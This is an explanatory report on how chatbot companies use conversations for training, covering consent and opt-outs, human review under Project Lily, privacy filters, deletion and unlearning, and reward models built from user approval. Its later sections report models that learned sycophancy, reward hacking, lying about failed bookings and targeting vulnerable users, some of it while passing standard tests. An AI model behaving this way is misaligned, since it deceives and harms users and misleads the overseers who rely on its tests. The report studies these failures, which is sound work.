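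One reason is that few people read the documents. About 24% of Malki and colleagues' participants said they had read the privacy policy or terms of a chatbot they used. Roughly as many had learned how personal data is handled from blogs and forums, and half of those had not read the policy. In the United States, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 chatbot users to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 2.38 for reviewing privacy policies or terms and 2.30 for feeling well informed before starting to use a chatbot. They recruited through social media and friends, and their participants were younger and better educated than Americans overall, so the figures may not hold for the whole country.

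Users can hardly be blamed for not reading privacy policies. King and colleagues cite earlier research which found that it would take hundreds of hours to read the policies a person encounters online. A notice that relies on every customer reading it will therefore mostly inform journalists, researchers and competitors.

### Reading the notice and misunderstanding it

Malki and colleagues also tested whether people understood an opt-out when they saw one. They showed them a mock settings page, modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and asked what would happen if the user opted out of training. Just over half (54%) chose the correct answer, that the company would not use the user's data for future training but the model would keep what it had already learned from that data. Another 36% thought that opting out would also remove what the model had learned. The remaining 10% thought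 that the company would keep training on the user's data anyway.

Nearly half got it wrong even though the setting was on the screen and the right answer was one of three choices. Reading more would have helped the people who expected the model to forget only if the notice addressed that point. OpenAI accurately tells users that opting out covers new conversations, but does not explain what happens to the old ones. If the tenant from the earlier example opts out after a model has trained on her complaint about the letter, that model keeps whatever it learned.

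Users who mistakenly believe that opting out undoes past training have no reason to opt out before a sensitive conversation, because they think doing it later will work just as well. A sentence next to the opt-out switch could correct this: "Opting out does not undo training already done on your chats."

Better wording is unlikely to help the people who wrongly thought the company would ignore their choice, because they may have understood the promise but not believed it. Participants in the survey by Gumusel and colleagues tended to disagree that chatbots handle their data securely and responsibly, with an average rating of 1.98 out of 5.

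### Warnings inside the chat

Since few people read policies, a company could instead inform users in the conversation itself, when they are about to reveal something. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tried this with ten computer science students at an American university. They built an imitation of ChatGPT and gave the students ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and searching contracts, using material that contained names, addresses and other personal details. The students did not know the study was about privacy.

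Each student completed one session with the plain chatbot and then another with a privacy panel. When a student tried to send a message containing personal details, the panel appeared beside the chat and listed those details. It offered to delete each one, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one. It also had a button that led to the training opt-out and a short set of questions and answers about privacy. At least a week before the first session and at least a week after the last, the students wrote down what they could do to protect sensitive information when using ChatGPT.

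The students seem to have learned from the panel to disguise details. Three mentioned this before the sessions, and all ten did afterwards. Only one student named the opt-out afterwards, down from two before, despite the button. The students had practised disguising details throughout the second session, whereas they could ignore the opt-out shortcut. They may also have known more than these counts show, since a student who leaves the opt-out off a list may still remember it when asked.

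The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how well such a panel would work for the public. It does suggest that people won't necessarily remember a control just because it is placed where they can see it. It also shows that people with technical training don't always understand how their data is used. One master's student who had used ChatGPT daily for about two and a half years wrote before the sessions that "it's not very clear how this data could be used".

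### What users want

Knowing what users understood doesn't tell us what they would choose. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT. They used contextual integrity, a theory that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Participants rated 14 kinds of personal information as "highly sensitive", "sensitive" or "not sensitive", and 82% put chatbot conversations in one of the first two categories. They considered these conversations more sensitive than the contents of emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Of the participants, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their finances.

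The main part of the survey was an experiment. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The researchers randomly varied seven details:

- who received the conversations, such as a hospital or a big technology company;
- where the recipient was;
- the purpose, such as training future AI models, personalising advertising or fighting terrorism;
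- which conversations the recipient got;
- whether the participant had been asked for consent, only informed, or not informed;
- whether the conversations were anonymous;
- whether software had removed identifying details.

The recipient, the place, the purpose and the subject of the conversations made no detectable difference. People rated sharing for training future models about the same as sharing for advertising. Removing identifying details helped a little, and so did anonymity, at least for how appropriate the sharing seemed. When the participant had not been informed, people rated the sharing 4.2 points lower for appropriateness and 2.4 points higher for concern than when someone had asked for consent.

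Tran and colleagues take this as evidence that informed consent matters to users, but their estimates support only the narrower conclusion that participants objected to not being told. Participants who were merely informed in the scenario gave almost the same ratings as those who were asked for consent, and the difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance. On these results, a clear notice would do about as much good as a request for permission, which favors companies that use an opt-out. But the scenarios mentioned only that someone had asked for consent, not whether the participant had given it. The difference might have been much larger if the participant had said yes in the scenario, or had said no and the company had gone ahead anyway.

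All the effects were also small compared with the general dislike of the idea. The model's estimated rating for sharing chats with an American hospital to improve people's experience of AI was only 41 out of 100, on the disapproving side, even when consent was requested, the conversations were anonymous and identifying details were removed. Without those three protections, the estimate fell to about 34. The scenarios were about sharing chats with someone else, though, and users might feel differently about OpenAI training on conversations it already has.

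Other answers suggest that many do. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 73.9% of participants were slightly concerned or not concerned at all about companies training on chat histories. This worried them less than any other scenario in the survey, including one in which a chatbot tricked someone into giving away bank details. Even Tran and colleagues' participants were fairly willing (63 out of 100 on average) to give chatbots access to their chat history in return for more personal answers, though they refused to trade their emails or search history.

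These results are consistent if people regard their conversations as private but see little harm in a company learning from them. They may be unconcerned partly because of the misunderstandings described above, such as the belief that they can remove what a model has learned from them. None of the surveys explained the consequences of training in detail and then asked again, so they can't show how many people would change their minds.

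### The effect of defaults

Only 15 of Malki and colleagues' 211 participants (7.1%) said that they had opted out of training. This is the closest these studies come to measuring an opt-out rate, but it is self-reported and the sample is small. Some people may have misremembered, and others may have used a chatbot that didn't train on their chats anyway.

Even among the 61 people who knew about the option, at most 15, or about a quarter, used it. (Malki and colleagues write that three-quarters had not, but give the number as 41 of 61, which is two-thirds.) Gumusel and colleagues found that 41% of their participants thought they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. The samples differ, and reviewing settings is easier than turning training off, but the gap is what one would expect if people often don't act on their good intentions.

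Perhaps so few people opt out because they don't mind, which the low level of concern supports, or because they keep whatever setting the company has chosen. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people tend to keep default options. The 150 participants in Malki and colleagues' survey who didn't know about the opt-out had no opportunity to use it, so their inaction didn't express a preference. Under an opt-in system, the same people would probably have contributed nothing unless the company asked them directly, and their inaction wouldn't have shown what they wanted either.

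None of these studies compared default settings. A proper test would randomly assign new users to have training on by default, have it off by default, or see a screen that made them choose before they could start. If most people who had to choose allowed training, companies could reasonably argue that their default matches what users want, but if most refused, companies would currently be collecting data that people would withhold if asked.

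Companies could estimate how much defaults affect users' agreement to training without running a new experiment. Google trains on adults' chats by default but on those of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in, so it could compare how many in each group contribute. The comparison would be rough because the groups differ in age. Anthropic has better evidence because it switched its consumers from one default to the other in 2025. Comparing the share of users who allowed training before and after that change would come close to showing how much their agreement depended on the default.

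## Who reads the conversations, and can a user take them back?

ChatGPT users who leave the training setting on also allow people to read their conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real prompts and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. Contractors sometimes read whole conversations, though without usernames.

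### Project Lily

In the reported task, a reviewer states what the user was trying to do, compares four answers, marks passages in them, and scores each answer from one to seven. If the tenant's conversation from the earlier example reached a reviewer, he might write that she wanted a short, polite letter stating what her landlord owed. He might mark a sentence that threatened a lawsuit and give a low score to any letter that left out the amount. OpenAI could turn such scores into comparison pairs for a reward model.

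The reviewers also check style. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), they look for condescension, emojis, stock AI phrases and sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI's GPT-4o had become notorious for sycophancy. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but must not claim human experience with phrases such as "I know what that's like". Accounts of the leak differ on how far reviewers grade accuracy, and Tech Times UK reports that they only flag obvious mistakes.

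One reviewer called the work "very rote", although it reportedly paid more than $50 an hour. The reviewer also said that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. If so, two reviewers could score the same answer differently because they were following different instructions, and a model trained on those scores would learn from the inconsistent rules as well as from the reviewers' judgment.

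Reviewers may know more about a user than the conversation reveals. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Contractors also read conversations in which people had asked the chatbot to keep secrets.

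The leak does not show how many users' conversations OpenAI has passed to reviewers, or how often its filter has failed to remove personal details. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users suing OpenAI allege that outsiders review millions of conversations. The allegation does not establish the number, but millions is possible. If 500 reviewers each read 50 conversations a day, 250 days a year, they would read 6.25 million. Even if each conversation came from a different person, that would be under 1% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. At that rate, no human would review most people's chats in a given year, but users have no way of knowing whether theirs were read.

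### What the companies said about it

OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but acknowledged that some sensitive details get through. Constantin writes that OpenAI did not answer when asked where it had told users about human reviewers. After publication, the company pointed to a help page.

OpenAI says on its current consumer data page that authorised staff and outside service providers may access content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It says that it logs all access and trains staff in privacy before they can see any content. People may still read the conversations of users who opt out, because the company also allows access to investigate abuse, provide support and handle legal matters.

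But a user could easily have read a page with no express statement that people read chats. The day after the report, Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, searched OpenAI's help article on model training and its European privacy policy, and found no such statement in either. ChatGPT's opening screens in 2022 had been clearer about this.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, as it confirmed to 404 Media. According to Constantin, it reviews conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company usually limits the personal information contractors receive, but that those working on projects to personalise its AI may access some of it.

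### How a privacy filter finds identifiers

OpenAI says it uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information before review. Older filters mostly search for patterns, such as the digits of a phone number or the @ in an email address. They have trouble with a word like "Jordan", which could refer to a colleague or a country.

OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter describes a small language model that labels text instead of writing it. The model uses the words on both sides of each token to estimate which label fits. The labels cover eight categories of private information: people's names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. They also mark where each identifier begins and ends. A final step chooses the most probable coherent sequence of labels, so that the filter masks a full address instead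 of scattered words from it. The software can then replace each identifier with a placeholder.

On a public benchmark that OpenAI had corrected for labelling mistakes, the filter found 98.08% of the identifiers. Of what it masked, 96.79% really was personal information. These are good scores, but small error rates add up over a long conversation. If a chat contained 20 identifiers and the filter had an independent 98.08% chance of catching each, the probability that at least one survived would be

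1 − 0.9808²⁰ ≈ 0.32,

or nearly one in three. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the share of chats with a leak could be lower than this.

The benchmark may also be easier than real chats. When OpenAI tried the filter on a specialised kind of text, fine-tuning raised its combined score for finding identifiers and avoiding false alarms from 54% to 96%. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, which should help, but its announcement doesn't include an error rate for ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and makes more mistakes in short texts, which have little context. It similarly told 404 Media that details were especially likely to slip through in shorter sessions.

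OpenAI also states that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool". Removing identifiers from a text, or de-identification, can still leave its author recognisable.

### Recognising a person without a name

Suppose a filter works perfectly on this invented message, replacing every name, place and date with a word in capitals:

> I'm NAME and I teach the cello at the only music school in PLACE. I broke my wrist when the stage collapsed at our spring concert on DATE, and since then the head has been giving my pupils to her nephew. Nobody knows yet, but I'm leaving in the summer. Please help me write to the governors.

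Anyone who worked at the school would know who wrote it, and would learn about the resignation. A stranger could search the news for a stage collapse at a school concert. The head and her nephew are recognisable too, although they may never have used a chatbot or agreed to anything.

No single clue would be enough to identify the writer. Suppose the writer lives in a region where 500 people teach music. If one in 20 of them teaches the cello, 25 candidates remain, and probably only one of them had the accident. The memory summary that reviewers see could reveal the region even after the filter had removed it from the message.

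Search queries are usually much shorter than chats, but they can be enough to identify someone. In 2006, the internet company AOL published millions of queries after replacing its users' names with numbers, and reporters at *The New York Times* identified one woman from her searches.

A stricter filter could also delete the cello, the wrist and the nephew, but the letter is about those details, and without them a reviewer could no longer tell whether the chatbot had written it well. A company that wants people to judge a chatbot's help with personal problems has to let them see some details of those problems.

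The practical risk depends on who gets the text. A contractor who has never heard of the school is unlikely to work out who wrote the message and has little reason to try. OpenAI promises in its *US privacy policy* (2026) not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it, and the company requires its service providers to keep content confidential. Despite these protections, someone showed a journalist real prompts from Project Lily. If a conversation leaks, people who know the author may read it.

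### Opting out and deleting

Users who regret a conversation may reach first for the training setting, which is the wrong tool for removing it. As OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains, turning the setting off neither deletes nor hides saved chats. Archiving a chat makes no difference to whether the company may train on it. Even for the new conversations that it covers, the opt-out has gaps:

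- Voice mode has its own control for sharing data.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for material from the user's programming environment.
- During sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI may use content to improve its models even if the user has opted out.

The last exception is meant to strengthen safeguards against misuse. It affects far fewer people than the other two, but it means that the main switch does not fully opt out everyone who uses it. Cornelißen also points out that users cannot check whether a company respects their choice.

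OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons. It says it may also keep chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, a step it may take if the user allowed training. Neither its privacy policy nor its help page gives a deadline for that step, so even a user who deletes a chat the next morning can't tell whether she did it in time.

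Once OpenAI has separated a copy of a conversation from the user's account, it may be unable to find that copy if the user asks to have it deleted. It could try to match the text to its author, but it has promised not to. De-identification therefore protects a user from curious employees but makes it harder for her to withdraw what she wrote. A company could avoid this problem by keeping a secret code that links each copy to an account for a few months. This would make deletion possible during that time, but anyone who obtained the codes could undo the de-identification.

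A court can also override a company's promise to delete. On 13 May 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations during a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the company had to keep consumers' chats indefinitely, though the obligation ended on 26 September. A consumer who deleted a chat that June would reasonably have expected it to be gone by the end of July, but OpenAI still had to keep it. As of October, the newspaper was still demanding that OpenAI keep some data from April to September.

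These rules apply to stored text, but they do not change a model that has already trained on it or affect what a reviewer remembers from reading it.

### Removing a conversation's influence from a model

A model does not store each conversation separately, where a developer could delete it. Training on the tenant's chat slightly changes a very large number of the model's internal values, and training on the next chat changes many of the same values again. Her complaint may also have affected the model indirectly. If a reviewer's scores helped to train a reward model, they influenced how the chatbot learned to answer thousands of other people.

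The most reliable way to remove a conversation's influence from a model is to retrain it. The developer goes back to a version trained before the conversation was used, removes the conversation from the data, and repeats everything that followed. If the conversation was used only in the later stages, the developer could start from the pretrained model and avoid the most expensive part, but would still have to retrain any reward model that used the conversation, repeat the reinforcement learning and test the result. No company would do this for each request, though it could collect requests and leave those conversations out of the next model.

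Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of a person's data with less computation than retraining the whole model. In one approach, the developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model that used them, this time without them. This guarantees that the removed data no longer influence the answers, but the approach suits small models better than a chatbot built as one large model.

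For large language models, researchers mostly use approximate unlearning methods. They train the model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. These methods can suppress a fact or passage in ordinary use, but the information sometimes comes back when someone rephrases the question or fine-tunes the model again. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. It is hard to prove that it worked, because the obvious test is to compare the result with a model that never saw the data, and the developer used unlearning to avoid the expense of building that model.

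Unlearning therefore remains experimental for large chatbots, and is better suited to removing a known passage or topic than the faint influence of one person's chats. OpenAI does not offer it to users as a way to withdraw their chats. If ChatGPT gives false information about someone, they can ask for a correction or removal, and the company will consider the request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* says that people can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs. The company could do so by blocking certain answers, which would help a person whose address the chatbot keeps giving out, but would not change what the model learned in training.

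### Can a chatbot repeat what someone told it?

Most of a conversation's influence on a model is too diffuse for anyone to notice. The worrying exception is memorisation, in which a model learns a piece of its training text well enough to reproduce it. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to output long passages from their training data word for word, sometimes including names and contact details. Larger models tend to memorise more. A model is much more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs many times in its training data, but it can also reproduce one that occurs only once.

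Nearly all of this evidence concerns text from the web. OpenAI's page on how it develops its models says that ChatGPT's answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet, such as public figures. A private conversation usually exists in one copy, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. For both reasons, a stranger is less likely to be able to extract the tenant's chat than a famous speech.

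The risk also depends on how the developer uses the chat. In reinforcement learning, the tenant's message serves only as a prompt, so the model isn't taught to write it. Fine-tuning on an example reply is riskier because the model learns to write the reply, and training may repeat a small set of examples several times. A good reply to the tenant would be a letter containing her address, her landlord's name and the amount he owes. If the filter missed those details, the developer would be training the model to produce them.

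Outsiders can't easily measure this risk for ChatGPT, because they would need to know which private conversations OpenAI trained on. The company could measure it by adding invented conversations with unique phone numbers to the training data, then testing whether the finished model can be made to reveal the numbers. If few of the numbers could be extracted, that would be good evidence that ordinary users' details are safe from extraction. The risk from reviewers and leaked logs would remain, because people can read those conversations without extracting them from a model.

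## What does a model learn when it is trained on users' approval?

A user's reactions can change how a chatbot treats other people even if the chatbot never repeats anything she wrote. When a developer trains a model to win approval, the model learns to produce whatever people approved of in the training data. That may include correct answers and well-written letters, but also praise, agreement or cheerful goodbyes. Researchers have rewarded models for several kinds of approval, from heart reactions to long conversations. The results range from modest improvements to a chatbot that encouraged drug abuse in simulated therapy.

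### From comparisons to a score

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Developers usually fit these scores with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The developer trains the reward model on pairs that people have already judged, adjusting it to make their choices more probable. It does this by minimising −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected). This is 0.31 if the chosen answer scored one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scored one point lower, so the largest corrections come from pairs where the model scored the rejected answer much higher.

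The formula has no term for truth or the user's interests. If people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time, the best-fitting scores put the flattering answer about 0.4 points ahead. A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will flatter everyone, including the 40% who preferred frankness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper, describes this pressure in terms of *N*, the number of candidate answers from which the system picks the best. When *N* is larger, the selected answers have more extreme scores.

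Real users rarely compare two answers; they usually see one and may or may not react to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters by splitting the pairs in a public dataset and training a reward model on single answers marked good or bad. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a model trained on the pairs. A company can therefore build a usable reward model from ordinary reactions if it has enough of them.

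### When flattery wins

Developers seldom train on users' approval alone. In the simplest arrangement, they add it to a main reward for qualities such as accuracy:

*R* = *R*_main + *λ*·*R*_user

The weight *λ* sets how much the user's approval counts. In an invented example, a tenant asks whether she would win in court. A frank answer, which tells her that her claim is weak, scores 0.8 on quality and 0.55 on approval. A flattering answer, which tells her that she has a strong case and every right to be angry, scores 0.6 on quality and 0.85 on approval.

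| Weight on approval (*λ*) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.075 | 1.025 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.45 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total reward when 0.6 + 0.85*λ* > 0.8 + 0.55*λ*, that is, when *λ* is above about 0.67. This threshold varies between conversations. If the flattering answer had scored 0.78 on quality, the threshold would have been about 0.07. A small weight on approval should therefore change a chatbot first where the main reward is nearly the same for different answers, as it often is when they differ in tone.

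Most developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, which makes the switch gradual. With a penalty of strength *β*, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting odds of the flattering answer by e^(Δ/*β*), where Δ is that answer's lead in total reward. If both answers were equally likely at the start and *β* is 0.1, the model flatters the tenant 38% of the time at *λ* = 0.5 and 73% of the time at *λ* = 1. Halving *β* raises the 73% to 88%.

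The outcome therefore depends on what the approval signal measures, how much weight it gets, and what the other rewards and penalties can catch.

### Longer conversations and returning users

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on users' behaviour. They worked at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They labelled a reply engaging if the user kept writing after it, and not engaging if it was one of the last before the user left. They also treated a click on the button for a new reply as a sign of dissatisfaction. Users could therefore help train the reward model just by chatting or leaving.

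The chatbot generated four candidate replies to each message, and the reward model selected which one to show. The team did not retrain the chatbot. In a 30-day live test, the team gave each group of new users either the plain chatbot or a version with one of three reward models.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
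| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The retention figures have a margin of error of about ±4.5 points, so the order of the other two rewards is less certain. In other tests, which measured only conversation length, the best system increased it by up to 70%.

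Star ratings were a poor signal. About 84% were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. A model trained to predict at least three stars increased conversation length by 9.8%, which suggests that the useful information was in the ratings below three stars.

The experiment is strong evidence that users' behaviour can be used to make a chatbot more engaging, because it randomly assigned large groups of real users. It can't show whether those users were better off, since a person might chat for a long time because they enjoy it or because they can't stop. The paper is also unfinished in places, with an "X" where some of the numbers should be.

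A later paper, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), reports a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned on day seven rose by 2.6 percentage points, but total active minutes per user did not change. A company can apparently optimise for return visits without keeping people talking longer, though a return visit doesn't prove that the user benefited either.

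### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues varied the weight instead. Meta had already trained on BlenderBot 3's public conversations, but this experiment used its mass-market assistant, Meta AI. Users could press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they did for about one reply in 1,000. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is only a correlation, since people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it.

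Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They then trained three new versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

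| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The gain at the lower weight barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

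Han and colleagues write in their introduction that they achieved up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. That is hard to accept for the version with the most hearts, whose helpfulness score fell by 16% in their results. The percentage may exaggerate the loss, though, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores have a clear meaning. If these are raw scores, the drop of 0.25 points means the helpfulness model predicts that an annotator would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

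The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to offset those low scores.

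The model also learned to say goodbye. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

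The helpfulness reward may not have discouraged the goodbyes because Meta paired each reward with its own set of prompts. The formula above applies both rewards to the same answer, but while the model was training for hearts, an unhelpful goodbye did not necessarily lose points for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high enough on helpfulness. They had not tested this, but it addresses the problem more directly than lowering the weight.

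### Learning to target the vulnerable

Even when most users dislike flattery or bad advice, their ratings can fail to outweigh everyone else's, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played its users and gave it a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make the approved kinds of answer more likely and the disapproved kinds less likely.

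The simulated conversations covered four situations:

- a user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs;
- a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot can see the error;
- a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time;
- a user asks a question that reveals their political views.

The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug abuse, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. These answers got a thumbs up from the simulated users, who could not see that a booking had failed or who wanted encouragement.

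The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those few harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. If it had to give everyone the same answer, appropriate advice would earn the most approval. But a chatbot reads the conversation before it replies, so it can earn even more by treating people differently. The vulnerable users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible, but the result held without such explicit hints.

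This behaviour would be hard to catch. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

The safeguards were disappointing too. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking scenario, however, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

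The users were all simulated. The researchers chose situations where they expected harmful behaviour and designed the users to reward it, and they call their setup for advice about harmful choices unrealistic. In the basic experiments, approval was also essentially the whole reward, which helps explain why the results were so much worse than Meta's. The study shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit vulnerable users if their ratings favour harm, but not how many such users there are or whether a released chatbot has learned to do this.

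A model can exploit even a signal that seems harder to fake. The coding assistant Cursor learns partly from whether programmers keep its edits, which is a stricter test than a heart reaction. The company behind it still calls reward hacking especially acute when a model trains on live use. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, the assistant learned to issue broken commands to avoid bad scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

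### What corrections can teach

A developer learns from a heart that someone liked a reply, and can learn from a correction what was wrong with one. Corrections are also more common than praise. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a model to classify users' messages in WildChat, the public collection of chats. In about 27% of the messages, users tried a request again with some feedback, and in only 1.25% they expressed satisfaction.

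In one method, a model rewrites its poor reply after reading the user's next message. Training then teaches it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In a test with a small Llama model, an automatic judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The judge preferred Llama's answers 32.5% of the time before training and 52% afterwards. In a smaller comparison, ten people preferred the trained model to the untrained one about 73% of the time.

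Jin and colleagues also trained a version on answers regenerated without the user's feedback, and it reached 46.3%. The corrections and the details that came with them therefore account for roughly six of the 19.5 points of improvement. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the test of general helpfulness mentioned earlier, the two versions were almost level at 35.2% and 34.7%. This is good evidence that corrections help a model satisfy the kind of people who wrote them, but weak evidence that they make it better in general. The study also reports better reasoning after training on corrections of mathematical errors, but those corrections came from simulated users.

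Other results are encouraging. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from 186,000 examples of feedback in real chats, without asking anyone to compare answers. It matched or beat conventional reward models, and improved when the feedback came from more users. Jin and colleagues found that a model learned more from conversations with 1,268 people than from the same amount of data from ten.

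Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on users' next messages. All four got better at following instructions, though two improved by less than half a point. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden preferences of the person in the conversation. That is reassuring if the person wants a correct answer, but if the tenant objects because she doesn't like hearing that her claim is weak, the same method could teach the model to tell her it is strong.

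Some studies also urge caution because they find that users' approval is a noisy signal. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused. When the researchers trained models towards praised replies and away from criticised ones, the results were mixed, and one model did worse on a test of difficult requests. Feedback was also hard to detect. In fully labelled conversations, their automatic classifier caught only about 36% of the messages that contained it.

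With filtering, Jin and colleagues' rewriting method gained 23.4 points on their test of real users' requests, compared with only 2.5 without it. Their filter discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, but this may discard some of the most valuable corrections. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at repairs that a model could make only with the user's help, their automatic judge preferred the repaired answer in just 34% of cases from real conversations for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A filter with the same bias would discard many of the corrections that the model could not have made on its own.

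A developer can also decide what each part of a message should change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes splitting feedback into changes the task required, refinements that apply only under certain conditions, and content the model should not learn from. The tenant's complaint about the missing amount could change the model's usual behaviour, because she had asked for the amount to be included. Her wish for a polite letter should affect only similar requests, and an insult need not change anything.

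### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

Many researchers blame human ratings for sycophancy. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for people's well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. The paper cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates, the best known of which was the GPT-4o update in April 2025. Newer studies suggest that ratings are only part of the explanation.

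Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. After fine-tuning on example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may be more to blame for sycophancy than users' tastes.

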